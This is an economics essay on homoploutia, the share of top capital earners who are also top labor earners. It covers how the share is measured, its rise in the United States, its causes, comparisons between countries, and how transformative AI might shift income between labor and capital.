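# Transformative AI and the Overlap Between Capital Owners and Top Earners

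## Income from work, income from ownership, and transformative AI

Homoploutia is the economist Branko Milanovic's word for a society in which the same people are rich from both their work and what they own. The United States has moved in that direction. About three in ten of the households in the top tenth by income from ownership are now also in the top tenth by income from work. That share would have been close to zero in the capitalism that nineteenth-century economists pictured. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change both kinds of income at once, and not necessarily in the same direction. For example, software that cuts a corporate lawyer's fees may also raise the price of shares the lawyer owns.

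### Two kinds of income

Labor income is what people receive for working: wages, salaries, bonuses and, in most datasets, the earnings of the self-employed. Capital income is what people receive for owning assets, mainly interest, dividends and rent. Berman and Milanovic (2021) point out in *Homoploutia* that economists disagree even in theory about how to classify private pensions and capital gains, the profit from selling an asset for more than it cost. The income of owners who run their own firms is also hard to classify. Much of their profit counts as capital income in US tax data, but research by Smith and colleagues, which Berman and Milanovic cite, finds that a large part of it is really a return to the owners' own management. These owners may therefore appear to have high capital income in one dataset and high labor income in another.

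The income of a whole economy can be divided the same way, into a labor share that goes to workers and a capital share that goes to owners. Official US statistics calculate the labor share by dividing labor compensation by the value of output, according to the notes to *Business Sector* (2026), a data series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. For much of the twentieth century, economists thought the two shares barely moved, a pattern they called Bowley's Law after Arthur Bowley. Longer records show more movement. Milanovic, in *Capitalism, Alone* (2019), quotes Thomas Piketty's estimates that capital took between 20 and 40 percent of British national income from 1770 to 2010, and that in France it took more than 45 percent in the 1860s and less than 15 percent in the 1940s.

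The labor share of U.S. nonfarm business income fell from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026), then to 52.8 percent in the second quarter (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). Most of this decline came before current AI, since the share had already settled at around 54 to 57 percent after 2010.

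A rising capital share usually makes incomes more unequal, because few people own much capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everybody receives the same to 100 if one person receives everything. In *A Vision For Egalitarian Capitalism*, an interview with Gilman and Feygin, Milanovic put the coefficient at about 90 for income from property in advanced countries and at 40 to 50 for income from labor before tax. He added that the richest tenth of Americans own more than 70 percent of the country's financial assets.

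But a higher capital share does not always raise inequality. Milanovic imagines a country where everyone draws the same proportion of income from capital. If the capital share rises, all incomes rise in the same proportion and inequality does not change. If the poor relied on capital more than the rich did, a higher capital share would reduce inequality. The effect therefore depends a good deal on who owns the capital and whether they also have high salaries.

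### Owners, managers, and people who are both

In what Milanovic calls classical capitalism, the rich lived from property and everyone else lived from wages. In the extreme version, neither group had any income from the other source. His model case is the United Kingdom before 1914. The American economist Thorstein Veblen called the rich in such a system the "leisure class". These societies were very unequal, but high salaries did not widen the gap.

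*Capitalism, Alone* uses a numerical example to show how inequality rises when capital owners are also high earners. A poor group receives 4 units of income from work and 1 from capital, while a rich group receives 4 from work and 16 from capital, so the rich group has four times as much income. If the rich group's labor income doubles to 8 and nothing else changes, it has 24 units against 5, almost five times as much, and two thirds of its income still comes from capital.

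In *The Managerial Revolution*, the American political theorist James Burnham (1941) argued that capitalists were losing their position as the ruling class. He defined a ruling class as a group that controls access to the instruments of production and gets favored treatment when society distributes the product. Capitalists had met this definition through their property, but they withdrew from running industry as it became technically complicated.

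Burnham described an imaginary car company to show who had taken control. The people he calls managers are the plant superintendents and operating executives who organize production. Other executives look after prices, sales and loans. Bankers and financiers use the firm in deals that span many companies. The stockholders, who legally own the company, mostly just collect dividends when the directors declare them. Burnham expected the managers to win by controlling the state, which would take over the major industries, rather than by buying the shares. He thought the transition had begun with the First World War and would take about fifty years, ending by the middle or late 1960s.

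That did not happen. In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, Orwell listed predictions that had already failed, including a German victory in the war and the defeat of the Soviet Union. These were mistakes about the war more than about ownership, and Orwell still found the general theory "extremely plausible", except for the United States, where he thought capitalism was vigorous. Later events counted more against the theory itself. Milanovic (2024) observes in *James Burnham's managerialism eighty years later* that the United States returned to a strongly capitalist ideology and that even China's economy became capitalist in practice.

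In *Capitalism, Alone*, Milanovic argues that managers did rise, but by becoming owners. Highly paid managers, physicians and investment bankers have to work for their salaries, but many also hold large financial assets that they inherited or saved out of their pay. In *The End of Upward Mobility*, Milanovic and Gilman (2026) describe managers as rising "into" capital, whereas Burnham described them as rising against it. Nobody knows whether inheritance or saving matters more, because researchers have not yet followed the same people over time, as Milanovic (2025) concedes.

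The word "homoploutia" comes from the Greek for "same" and "wealth". Milanovic and Gilman credit it to Milanovic's newer book, *The Great Global Transformation*, but Democratic Audit's *Book Review* (2019) had already found it in *Capitalism, Alone*.

Burnham defined his class by control, whereas Milanovic defines his by income. Burnham regarded engineers as "merely highly skilled workers", since they do not direct production. In Milanovic's elite, an engineer or a doctor with a big enough portfolio counts as much as a chief executive, even if they have no say over how any company uses its machines.

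### The overlap in a thousand households

Counting the people who are rich in both ways takes two rankings. Line up 1,000 households by labor income and call the first 100 labor-rich. Line up the same households again by capital income and call the first 100 capital-rich. The overlap is the share of capital-rich households that are also labor-rich. Berman and Milanovic write it as H10,10, for the two top tenths, and compute it as

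H10,10 = (10 / N) × (number of households in both top tenths),

where N is the number of all households. With 30 households in both groups, the result is 10/1,000 × 30, or 30 percent. The answer is the same if one starts from the labor-rich, because both groups contain 100 households.

The overlap fixes the size of all four groups:

| Overlap (H10,10) | Rich in both | Capital-rich only | Labor-rich only | Neither |
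|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent (strict classical capitalism) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| 10 percent (unrelated rankings) | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
| 30 percent (roughly the United States today) | 30 | 70 | 70 | 830 |
| 100 percent (identical top tenths) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

An overlap of 30 percent is three times what chance alone would produce (10 percent), but it still leaves 70 of the 100 capital-rich households outside the labor-rich group. A retired couple with a large portfolio would be only capital-rich, and a well-paid young surgeon with student debt would be only labor-rich.

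Berman and Milanovic find that in the United States, people in the top tenth by both income from work and income from ownership were also in the top tenth by total income in every year of their data. Milanovic's newer book makes this part of the definition of being rich in both ways and calls it a "triple coincidence", in a passage quoted in *Milanovic, Homoploutia and Credentialism* (Scambler, 2026). So 30 of the 100 households with the highest total income are rich in both ways.

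Berman and Milanovic expect people with high incomes from both work and ownership to be hard to dislodge from the top. If salaries fall or unemployment rises, they still have their assets, and if share prices collapse, they still have their salaries. That holds as long as a shock affects only one source of income or moves the two in opposite directions.

### Automation as a transfer of tasks

Economists often describe production as a set of tasks, each done either by workers or by capital, meaning machines, software and other equipment that firms own or rent. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats automation as the transfer of a task from workers to capital. When a firm stops paying a clerk to type in invoices and pays for a program that reads them, labor income becomes income for the program's owners. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect, and in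 their framework it always lowers labor's share of value added. New tasks that only people can do have the opposite effect.

Labor's share of income can fall without pay falling. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. They arrange the tasks in a sector along a scale from 0 to 1, with a threshold, I. Capital can do every task below the threshold, and firms use it for all of them because it is cheaper than labor. Only workers can do the tasks above the threshold. Firms spend the same amount on each task, so capital's share of income is I and labor's share is 1 − I. AI raises the threshold, which increases capital's share and reduces labor's.

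Wages follow from competition, which forces the price of the product down to its cost. If c is the cost of doing a task with capital, W is the wage, and the product's price is 1, then

c^I × W^(1 − I) = 1.

Because c is below 1, a higher threshold means a higher wage.

Suppose that capital does 40 percent of the tasks in a one-sector economy, that this share rises to 50 percent, and that using capital for a newly automated task is at first 20 percent cheaper than using a worker. Labor's share of income then falls from 60 to 50 percent. By the equations above, output rises by about 25 percent, wages by about 5 percent and capital income by about 57 percent.

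All of this assumes that firms can rent unlimited extra capital at a constant price. When Bastani and colleagues hold the capital stock fixed, wages fall in their benchmark scenario. If machines, chips and data centers are scarce, their owners collect more of the gain.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models the effect of more AI on wages as a productivity effect minus a displacement effect. AI makes production cheaper, which raises output and the demand for workers, but it also takes over tasks, which lowers that demand. In the model, the displacement effect is larger and wages fall when AI is a perfect substitute for labor, while wages rise when AI complements labor. Income shifts toward capital in both cases.

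A technology is a substitute when it replaces workers and lowers their pay, and a complement when it makes their work more valuable. The same program can be both. A system that drafts contracts may be a complement for the senior partner who checks them and brings in clients, and a substitute for the junior lawyer who used to write them. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) therefore ask how AI affects the value of particular kinds of expertise, as well as how many jobs it removes.

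### Transformative AI

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines transformative AI as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. It also quotes Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition, AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's definition, which is based on the technology's effects rather than its capabilities, is easier to meet, since an economy could be transformed while people still did some of the work. Together, the definitions describe AI that could do most or all economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

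As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Growiec and colleagues nonetheless consider the economic effects disappointing so far outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They suspect the causes are slow adoption and the time firms need to reorganize.

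Their paper expresses the passage from complement to substitute in one formula. Cognitive work in the economy, S, combines human work H and AI:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω).

The weight β lies between 0 and 1, and the exponent ω measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ω is below zero, adding AI makes each hour of human work more valuable but cannot raise S past a ceiling that depends on H. If ω is above zero, AI can produce S without any human work. Transformative AI is the second case, in which Growiec and colleagues expect labor's share of income to fall steeply as AI becomes cheaper and more capable.

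The overlap depends on how households rank, not on how much they receive. If AI halved every salary and doubled every dividend, the same 100 households would still top each ranking, and the same 30 would still be rich in both ways. The overlap would shrink only if households changed places, for example if AI replaced well-paid professionals who own many shares and electricians who own few took their places among the labor-rich. It would grow if the people whose work AI makes more valuable invested their higher pay in shares or received it as shares.

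The overlap could also stay at 30 percent but no longer matter much. If labor's share of income were near zero, there would still be 100 households with the highest labor income, but being among them would have little to do with how well a household lived. Which of these outcomes occurs depends first on how AI affects top salaries, and then on who owns the capital that earns the rest of income.

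## How the overlap is measured and how it grew in the United States

### Ranks and thresholds

Berman and Milanovic calculate the overlap afresh for each year, from the lowest labor income and the lowest capital income that still put a household in that year's top tenths. Written another way, H10,10 is a conditional probability,

H10,10 = Pr(capital-rich | labor-rich) = Pr(labor-rich | capital-rich),

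the chance that a household in one group is also in the other. If the groups differed in size, for example the top 1 percent by capital income and the top tenth by labor income, the answer would depend on which group one started from.

Take a place with 20 households, where each top tenth contains two. Sixteen of them earn less than $100,000 and receive less than $10,000 from what they own. The other four look like this:

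| Household | Labor income | Capital income | Labor-rich | Capital-rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | $400,000 | $2,000 | yes | no |
| Executive | $300,000 | $40,000 | yes | yes |
| Retired couple | $0 | $90,000 | no | yes |
| Shop owner | $120,000 | $10,000 | no | no |

One household, the executive's, is in both groups, so the overlap is 10/20 × 1, or 50 percent. If the retired couple's dividends rose tenfold, the overlap would still be 50 percent. But if the shop owner's capital income rose to $41,000, the shop owner would replace the executive in the top two by capital income, and the overlap would fall to zero even though the executive's income had not fallen.

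Because the measure uses ranks, 1950 can be compared with 2018 without adjusting for inflation or the size of the capital share. But most people own so little capital that a household can count as capital-rich without being rich from capital in any ordinary sense. *Capital and Labor Income Mobility* (Ranaldi, Bühler and Iacono, 2025) found a median capital income of about $99 a year in Norwegian tax records, with three quarters of the yearly figures below about $565.

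If capital income were unrelated to labor income, 10 percent of capital-rich households would also be labor-rich, the same share as among all households. Households in both groups would then make up 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of all households. A 10 percent share does not prove that the two rankings are unrelated, though, because capital-rich households could be concentrated at both ends of the labor ranking, some with very high pay and some with none.

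### From 10 percent to 30 percent

No single dataset covers the whole period since 1950, so Berman and Milanovic use three.

| Dataset | Years for the United States | What counts as capital income | What counts as labor income | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg Income Study, a collection of household surveys from many countries | 1974, 1979, 1986, 1991–2019 | Interest, dividends, rent, royalties | Pay and self-employment income | Household |
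| SCF+, an extended version of the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances | 1950–2016, mostly every three years | Interest, dividends, rent | Pay, self-employment income, income from a professional practice | Household |
| Distributional national accounts, which combine tax records, surveys and national totals | 1962, 1964, 1966–2020 | Income from housing, shares, interest, business assets and pension funds | Employees' compensation and part of self-employment income | Adult, with couples' income split equally |

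In 1950 the overlap was about 10 percent, the level expected if the two rankings were unrelated. It rose to about 25 percent by the early 1960s, fell to about 17 percent by 1985, and then rose to about 30 percent in 2018. Recent levels are the highest in the series. The three datasets stay within 5 percentage points of one another except in 1971, when the SCF+ sample was only a quarter to half its usual size and its estimate was far too low.

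All three datasets show the rise since 1985, so it is well established. The rise before 1962 was slightly larger, at about 15 points, but only SCF+ covers those years.

Surveys also have trouble reaching the rich. NPR's *The powerful millionaires hiding in plain sight* (2026) reports that, according to the economists Eric Zwick and Owen Zidar, only one in ten of the wealthy people whom the Federal Reserve's interviewers contact agrees to take part. Those who do take part often understate their capital income. These understatements have a fairly small effect on a measure based on ranks, since a household that reports half of its very large dividends is usually still in the top tenth.

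In all three datasets, the overlap partly reflects who marries whom, because a couple can count as both a top earner and a top capital owner. If a well-paid lawyer marries someone who inherited a portfolio, the household has high income from both work and capital, even though neither spouse does alone. The national accounts data split the couple's income equally, which makes each spouse appear to have high income from both.

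The share of capital-rich households at the bottom of the labor income ranking changed as much as the share at the top. The share in the bottom tenth fell from 19 percent in the mid-1980s to under 10 percent in 2019. In the Luxembourg data, capital-rich households were slightly more likely to be in the bottom tenth than in the top tenth in 1986. By 2018 they were more than three times as likely to be in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth.

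The full set of ranks shows that the change happened at the two ends:

| Position by labor income | Capital-rich households, 1986 | Capital-rich households, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 38 percent | 18 percent |
| Middle three fifths | 37 percent | 35 percent |
| Top fifth | 25 percent | 46 percent |

Many households in the bottom fifth probably have no earnings, and many of those must be retired. The average capital-rich household ranked at about the 45th to 48th percentile by labor income until the early 1990s and had risen to the 64th by 2019.

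The trend does not depend on the choice of the top tenth. When Berman and Milanovic use the top fifth instead, the overlap is about 10 points higher and follows almost the same path. The top 5 percent and the top 1 percent gave about the same figures as the top tenth until the mid-2000s and have given slightly lower ones since.

### Why the overlap rose

Berman and Milanovic look for the cause with a regression, which fits a line through yearly data, here from 1986 to 2020. They relate the overlap to three quantities from the national accounts data: the capital share of all income (S), the top tenth's share of labor income (L), and the top tenth's share of capital income (K).

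H10,10 = α + β_S S + β_L L + β_K K + ε

Here ε is whatever the line fails to explain. They run it with all three quantities together and then with each one alone.

| Quantity | Coefficient when used alone | Variation explained when used alone (R²) | Coefficient when all three are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth's share of labor income | 1.74 | 96 percent | 1.53 |
| Top tenth's share of capital income | 1.32 | 57 percent | 0.18 |
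| Capital share of all income | 1.55 | 29 percent | 0.22 |

When the top tenth's share of labor income is the only variable in the regression, each additional point in that share goes with 1.74 more points of overlap. With all three variables included, only the top tenth's share keeps a clear link to the overlap (p below 0.001). This link is not automatic, since the overlap depends only on ranks.

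The 96 percent fit is less impressive than it looks, because there are only 35 observations and both series rose over most of the period. Almost any two series that rise for 35 years will fit each other well, even if they are unrelated. Berman and Milanovic adjust their p-values for the similarity between consecutive years, and they get the same result over longer and shorter periods, but those adjustments do not fully protect against shared trends. A harder test would be whether the overlap rose most in the years when top pay grew fastest relative to other pay.

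This explanation also fits the 1950s poorly. In an article for the economics website ProMarket, Berman and Milanovic date the widening of pay to around 1980, but in the SCF+ data the overlap more than doubled before 1962, so something other than widening pay must be able to raise it. Berman and Milanovic say the data cannot settle the cause. The abstract of their 2021 draft said that rising inequality of labor income "contributed to" the overlap, but the abstract of the version published in 2024 omits this claim.

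If widening pay was the cause, it could have worked in two ways. High earners may have saved and invested a large part of their bigger salaries, which after some years gave them large capital incomes too. Alternatively, people who already had capital may have started taking demanding, well-paid jobs because those jobs paid more than before and lower marginal tax rates let them keep more of the pay. ProMarket's article adds that wealthy families may have stopped treating university as "luxury consumption" and begun to use it to get their children good jobs. Wealth may also help in the job market, since a person who can afford to turn down an offer can bargain harder.

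These two explanations predict different life histories. A saver has high pay first and high capital income years later, whereas an heir has the capital first. Telling them apart takes records that follow the same people for decades, but the American series consists of yearly snapshots. Ranaldi and colleagues used Norwegian records to follow 293,875 people born between 1960 and 1964 from 1993, when they were around 30, to 2018. Within this group the overlap rose steadily as people aged. Of those who moved up the ranking by total income, about 54 percent moved up in both kinds of income, 41 percent in labor income only, and almost none in capital income only.

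This fits saving better than inheritance as an explanation, but the gains in capital income are small. Among people who rose in both rankings, the median gain was about $31,000 a year in labor income and $308 in capital income. They still climbed an average of 31 percentiles in the capital ranking because most Norwegians have so little capital income. The study mostly covers ordinary careers and offers less evidence on how people reach the top tenth of both rankings.

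*Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* also uses Norwegian records, for 1993 to 2019, to compare the richest 0.1 percent of households with the median household. It attributes 36 percent of the difference in wealth to higher saving rates, 31 percent to inheritances, 28 percent to higher returns and only 5 percent to labor income. About a quarter of the richest households, the "New Money", started with negative wealth on average and got rich through high pay, very high saving and high returns. The "Old Money" inherited a lot and then added to it. So both routes exist, at least in Norway and for a group one-hundredth the size of the top tenth, but it is still unknown which of them raised the overlap in the United States.

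*Income Mobility of the Top One Percent* (Splinter and Larrimore, 2026) uses American tax records to follow individuals' total income since the 1970s. On average, 31 percent of people in the top 1 percent had left it a year later, and 63 percent had left after ten years. Most of those who left stayed in the top tenth, but 30 percent of the original group had fallen below it after a decade. An overlap of about 30 percent every year therefore need not consist of the same households each year. Ranking people in records like these separately by labor and capital income could test Berman and Milanovic's expectation that households in the overlap are hard to dislodge.

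The Norwegian results also suggest an explanation other than pay. If the overlap grows as people approach their late fifties, it may have grown in the United States partly because the baby boomers were aging. Their retirement would then reduce the overlap, since retired people have capital income but little or no pay. Falling interest rates may also have increased the overlap by reducing retired savers' income and moving some of them out of the capital-rich group. Berman and Milanovic do not adjust for age, so we can't tell from their series how much of the rise either effect explains.

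### How much the overlap added to inequality

Suppose an economy has ten households. One earns a salary of $200,000 and the other nine earn $60,000 each. One household also receives $100,000 from capital, and the others receive $5,000 each. If the highest salary and the highest capital income go to the same household, it has $300,000, or 34 percent of all income. If they go to different households, the richest has $205,000, or 23 percent. Salaries and capital incomes are just as unequal in both cases, so the gap comes only from whether the same household receives the highest of each.

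Economists describe this matching with a copula, a function that joins two distributions by saying how the ranks in one go with the ranks in the other. The distributions themselves stay as they are. Berman and Milanovic use a standard one, the Gumbel copula:

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)).

C(u, v) is the share of households that rank below u by labor income and below v by capital income, with ranks running from 0 to 1. The parameter θ sets how closely the two rankings agree. At θ = 1, the formula reduces to u × v, which means the rankings are unrelated.

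The overlap follows from the formula. The share of households in both top tenths is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + C(0.9, 0.9), and ten times that share is

H10,10 = 10 × (0.9^(2^(1/θ)) − 0.8).

With θ = 1 this gives 10 percent. An overlap of 17 percent, the American figure for 1985, corresponds to a θ of about 1.06, and an overlap of 30 percent to about 1.22. As θ grows without limit, the overlap approaches 100 percent. Berman and Milanovic choose θ slightly differently, using the correlation (ρ) between the two complete rankings. In their data the overlap closely tracks ρ, at roughly 0.52ρ + 0.10.

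This tool makes it possible to estimate what the top tenth's share of income would have been if the overlap had not grown. For every year from 1986 to 2020, the calculation takes the actual distributions of labor and capital income, matches them as loosely as in 1986, and adds up each household's two incomes. The top tenth's actual share rose by 10 points, from 37 to 47 percent. With the overlap held at its 1986 level, the share ends up about 2 points lower, so the growing overlap accounts for about a fifth of the increase. A second calculation lets the overlap rise but holds the capital share at its 1986 level, which lowers the top tenth's share by less than half a point.

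The remaining three quarters of the increase came from salaries and capital incomes each becoming more unequal. Economists have written a great deal about the capital share, but it played a small role and rose less than the other quantities. Even if the top tenths by salary and by capital income had been the same people in 2018, the top tenth would have received about 54 percent of all income.

These accounting results show how the top tenth's share changes if only the matching changes. In reality, other things would probably have changed too. If high earners also came to have high capital income by saving, their saving made capital income more unequal as well, and the calculation counts that effect separately. In that case, 2 points understates the effect of their saving on the top tenth's share.

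The choice of copula is another weak point. *Monetary policy and the joint distribution of income and wealth* (2023), a study of the euro area, avoids choosing a specific function because there is no clear theoretical reason to prefer one for income and wealth. Berman and Milanovic defend the Gumbel function as a good approximation but admit that, because it treats capital and labor income symmetrically, it cannot reproduce the many capital-rich households with little or no labor income. The function also slightly understates the overlap. The 2-point estimate is best treated as approximate.

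### What counts as capital income

All of these figures depend on how labor income is separated from capital income. Milanovic (2025) argues in *New capitalism III* that the distinction should rest on effort, since labor income takes effort while capital income requires only moving money into an investment. Datasets can't measure effort, so they sort income by the legal form in which people receive it.

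The main estimates of the overlap leave out capital gains, but Berman and Milanovic find that adding them to the national accounts series barely changes the results. Including capital gains could raise the overlap, because a well-paid manager whose shares gain value but pay no dividends would show more capital income after selling some. It could also lower the overlap, because a retired person with no salary who sells a second home would become capital-rich for a year. Adding pension and social insurance income also makes little difference to the estimates.

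The data count bonuses and exercised stock options as labor income, so a large stock award raises an executive's or AI engineer's labor income but not their capital income. Counting such awards as capital income would probably raise the overlap, because most people who receive them also have high salaries. Berman and Milanovic conclude that the growth of stock pay can't have caused the rise they measure, since it changes only the mix within labor income. They add that there are too few executives to move a statistic about the whole top tenth. Dividends on shares that executives keep do count as capital income.

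Business profits are hard to classify as income from capital or from work. Many American firms are "pass-through" businesses, which pay no corporate income tax because their profits are taxed as the owners' personal income. Owners of these firms have a tax reason to take their pay as profit instead of salary. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019) linked 11 million such firms to their owners to estimate how much of the profit depends on the owner. They compared firms whose owners had earned over $1 million and died before old age with similar firms whose owners lived. Profits fell by 82 percent after an owner's death and by 83 percent after an owner's retirement. Averaging over several groups of top earners, they concluded that about three quarters of top pass-through profit is a return to the owner's own skill, reputation and contacts.

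By Milanovic's test, most of that profit is labor income. The national accounts data, however, count none of the profit of S-corporations, a common type of pass-through firm, as labor income, though they count 70 percent of the profit of the other types. Among people with incomes over $1 million, 35 percent get most of their income from wages, but 67 percent get most of it from labor if three quarters of pass-through profit is counted as labor income.

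Zidar and Zwick's *The Everywhere Millionaire* (2026) counts roughly three million people worth at least $5 million who get most of their income from one private business, according to Lichtenberg's *The American Dream isn’t what you think it is* (2026). Many are dentists, car dealers and beverage distributors.

Reclassifying business owners' profits as labor income could raise or lower the overlap. Suppose a household needs $200,000 of labor income to be labor-rich and $30,000 of capital income to be capital-rich. A dentist whose S-corporation pays her a $150,000 salary and a $200,000 profit is only capital-rich if all the profit counts as capital income, and only labor-rich if all of it counts as labor income. If three quarters of it counts as labor income, she has $300,000 from labor and $50,000 from capital, so she is rich in both ways. A surgeon with a $400,000 salary and a $100,000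 profit from a similar firm is in the overlap if all the profit counts as capital income, but drops out if three quarters of it counts as labor income, because the remaining $25,000 is below the capital threshold.

Some of the rise in the American series could come from professionals splitting the same earnings between wages and profit. A surgeon who works in her own S-corporation, for example, has to pay herself a reasonable wage and can take the rest as profit, so a single job can make her look rich in both labor and capital income. A 1986 tax reform encouraged firms to become pass-through businesses, such as S-corporations, just as the overlap began to climb.

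Berman and Milanovic address this with two tests. The first drops the richest 1 percent, on the assumption that nearly all the relabeling happens there. This lowers the overlap slightly but hardly changes its path, and the correlation between the two series is above 0.99. The assumption may be too narrow, because three million owners are about 2 percent of American households and many people with smaller practices have the same tax incentive.

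In the other test, Berman and Milanovic use income as reported on tax returns and count all business income first as labor income and then as capital income. The level of the overlap changes, but from 1970 to 2000 both versions follow nearly the same trend as the main series. This is good evidence that relabeling did not produce the whole rise. The test doesn't cover the three-quarters split, however, and the dentist's case shows that a split can put people in the overlap whom neither extreme would put there. After 2000, both versions move away from the main series. Because the two versions still resemble each other, Berman and Milanovic attribute that gap to other differences between tax-return income and national income.

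## How the overlap differs between countries

Berman and Milanovic trace the overlap over seventy years, but only for the United States. For other countries, Milanovic calculated single figures from the Luxembourg Income Study, using surveys from 2015 to 2018. The overlap was almost 30 percent in the United States and Italy, 16 percent in Japan and South Korea, 9 percent in Hungary, and 8 percent in Brazil and Mexico. China had the highest overlap, 32 percent, but that figure comes from one survey in 2013.

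### Mexico, Europe and the United States

Out of 1,000 Mexican households, about 8 are in the top tenth by both capital income and income from work, 92 only by capital income and 92 only by income from work. Milanovic and Gilman write that the rich owners don't work for a wage, and that the well-paid doctors and lawyers own too little to reach the top tenth by capital income. In the United States, 30 or so households in 1,000 are in both groups. *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), the Italian version of Milanovic and Gilman's essay, puts their average capital income at about $20,500 per person a year. That is more than $80,000 for a family of four, enough to keep a surgeon's family comfortable for some time if she lost her job.

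Milanovic treats Mexico and Brazil as surviving examples of classical capitalism. But an overlap of 8 percent is much closer to the 10 percent expected if the two rankings were unrelated than to the zero expected under strict classical capitalism. A well-paid Mexican household is about as likely as any other Mexican household to be capital-rich.

Most large continental European countries lie in between. According to the Italian version of the essay, 2 to 2.5 percent of the population is rich in both ways in Spain, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, an overlap of 20 to 25 percent. For Italy, this is several percentage points below Milanovic's earlier figure. The gap may come from a newer survey or from the definition, since Milanovic and Gilman count only people who are also in the top tenth by total income. This extra condition makes no difference in the American data, but nobody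 has shown the same for Italy.

### The income mix of the whole population

The overlap describes only the two top tenths. A country could have an overlap of 30 percent whether the poorer half of its people owned nothing or owned a good deal. Ranaldi (2022) therefore introduced a measure of compositional inequality, which is how far the mix of capital and labor income differs between richer and poorer people. It is called the income-factor concentration (IFC) index:

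IFC = πw(Cπ − Cw) / 2B.

Here π is the capital share of all income and w is the labor share, so they add up to 1. Cπ and Cw are the concentration coefficients of capital and labor income. A concentration coefficient works like a Gini coefficient, except that it ranks people by total income. If everyone has the same capital income, Cπ is 0, and if the people with the highest total incomes receive nearly all of it, Cπ is close to 1.

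The IFC can be calculated from a graph that adds up capital income person by person, from the poorest to the richest. One curve shows how capital income would add up if everyone had the same mix of capital and labor income. Another shows strict classical capitalism, in which the richest people live only on capital and everyone else lives only on labor. B is the area between these two curves, and the IFC is the fraction of B that lies between the equal-mix curve and the curve for the actual country. The IFC is 0 if everyone has the same mix and 1 in strict classical capitalism. It is negative if poorer people rely on capital more than richer people do.

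An example economy has a total income of 100, of which the poorer half of the people share 30 equally and the richer half share 70 equally. Capital income is 20 of the 100, and the poorer half gets 2 of it. With two equal halves, a concentration coefficient is 0.5 minus the poorer half's share of that type of income. The poorer half gets 10 percent of the capital income and 35 percent of the labor income, so Cπ is 0.40 and Cw is 0.15. In the extreme case, the richest 14 percent of people would live entirely on capital, which makes B about 0.066. The IFC is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 / (2 × 0.066), or about 0.30. If the poorer half received 6 of the 20 units of capital income, both halves would get a fifth of their income from capital and the IFC would be 0.

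Ranaldi and Milanovic (2021), in *Capitalist systems and income inequality*, calculated the IFC and the Gini coefficient from 302 surveys in 47 countries between 1995 and 2018. They sort the countries into types:

| | Low or very low IFC | Intermediate IFC | High IFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Gini | Continental Europe, Canada, Australia, Taiwan, Slovakia | Russia, Japan, Italy | Nordic countries, Central Europe |
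| Intermediate Gini | China | United States, Israel | Uruguay |
| High Gini | None | Peru, Colombia, Dominican Republic | Most of Latin America, India |

Countries with a high IFC tend to have a high Gini too, but the correlation is only 0.25 to 0.28, so compositional inequality accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in income inequality between countries. This is weaker than the paper's phrase "rather strong relationship" suggests. The IFC also varies within Latin America. Peru's is 0.35, the same as the average for rich countries outside the Nordic group, although Milanovic and Gilman list Peru with Mexico as an example of the classical pattern.

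No country combines a low IFC with a high Gini, which would mean that rich and poor had the same mix of capital and labor income but very different amounts. Ranaldi and Milanovic call this combination "homoploutia", which is confusing because the word elsewhere refers to the overlap at the top. They name China and the United States as the closest cases. China fits fairly well, but the United States has a higher IFC than most rich countries. Although its overlap is high, rich and poor still have quite different mixes of income. This is possible because three in ten of the capital-rich can have high salaries while most poorer people have no capital income.

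### Equal pay beside concentrated ownership

The Nordic countries and Latin America have the same average IFC, 0.51. But their average Ginis are 0.36 and 0.54, and no Nordic country in the data has an average Gini as high as that of any Latin American country. Comparing the Nordic countries with other rich ones shows how this is possible:

| Average, 1995–2018 | Nordic countries | Other rich countries |
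|---|---|---|
| IFC | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Gini | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Capital share of income | 5.0 percent | 4.3 percent |
| Concentration coefficient of capital income | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Concentration coefficient of labor income | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Share of the top tenth's income that comes from capital | 11.7 percent | 7.4 percent |

The Gini of total income is the sum of a capital part, πCπ, and a labor part, wCw. In the Nordic countries, capital contributes 0.05 × 0.68, or about 0.03, and labor contributes 0.95 × 0.34, or about 0.32. In the other rich countries, capital contributes about 0.03 and labor about 0.38. Compared with those countries, concentrated ownership raises the Nordic Gini by less than one point on a scale of 100, while more equal labor income lowers it by about six. The Nordic countries can have rich owners and low inequality because the surveys record so little capital income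 compared with pay.

Ranaldi and Milanovic trace this pattern to a compromise between employers and unions in the 1930s. Owners kept the right to accumulate capital, and central wage bargaining kept pay differences small. Later tax changes favored owners further. In the early 1990s the Nordic countries began taxing capital income at a flat rate, well below the rate on labor income, and Sweden and Norway have since abolished their inheritance taxes. The richest tenth own 65 to 76 percent of all wealth in Denmark, Sweden and Norway, but less than half in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom.

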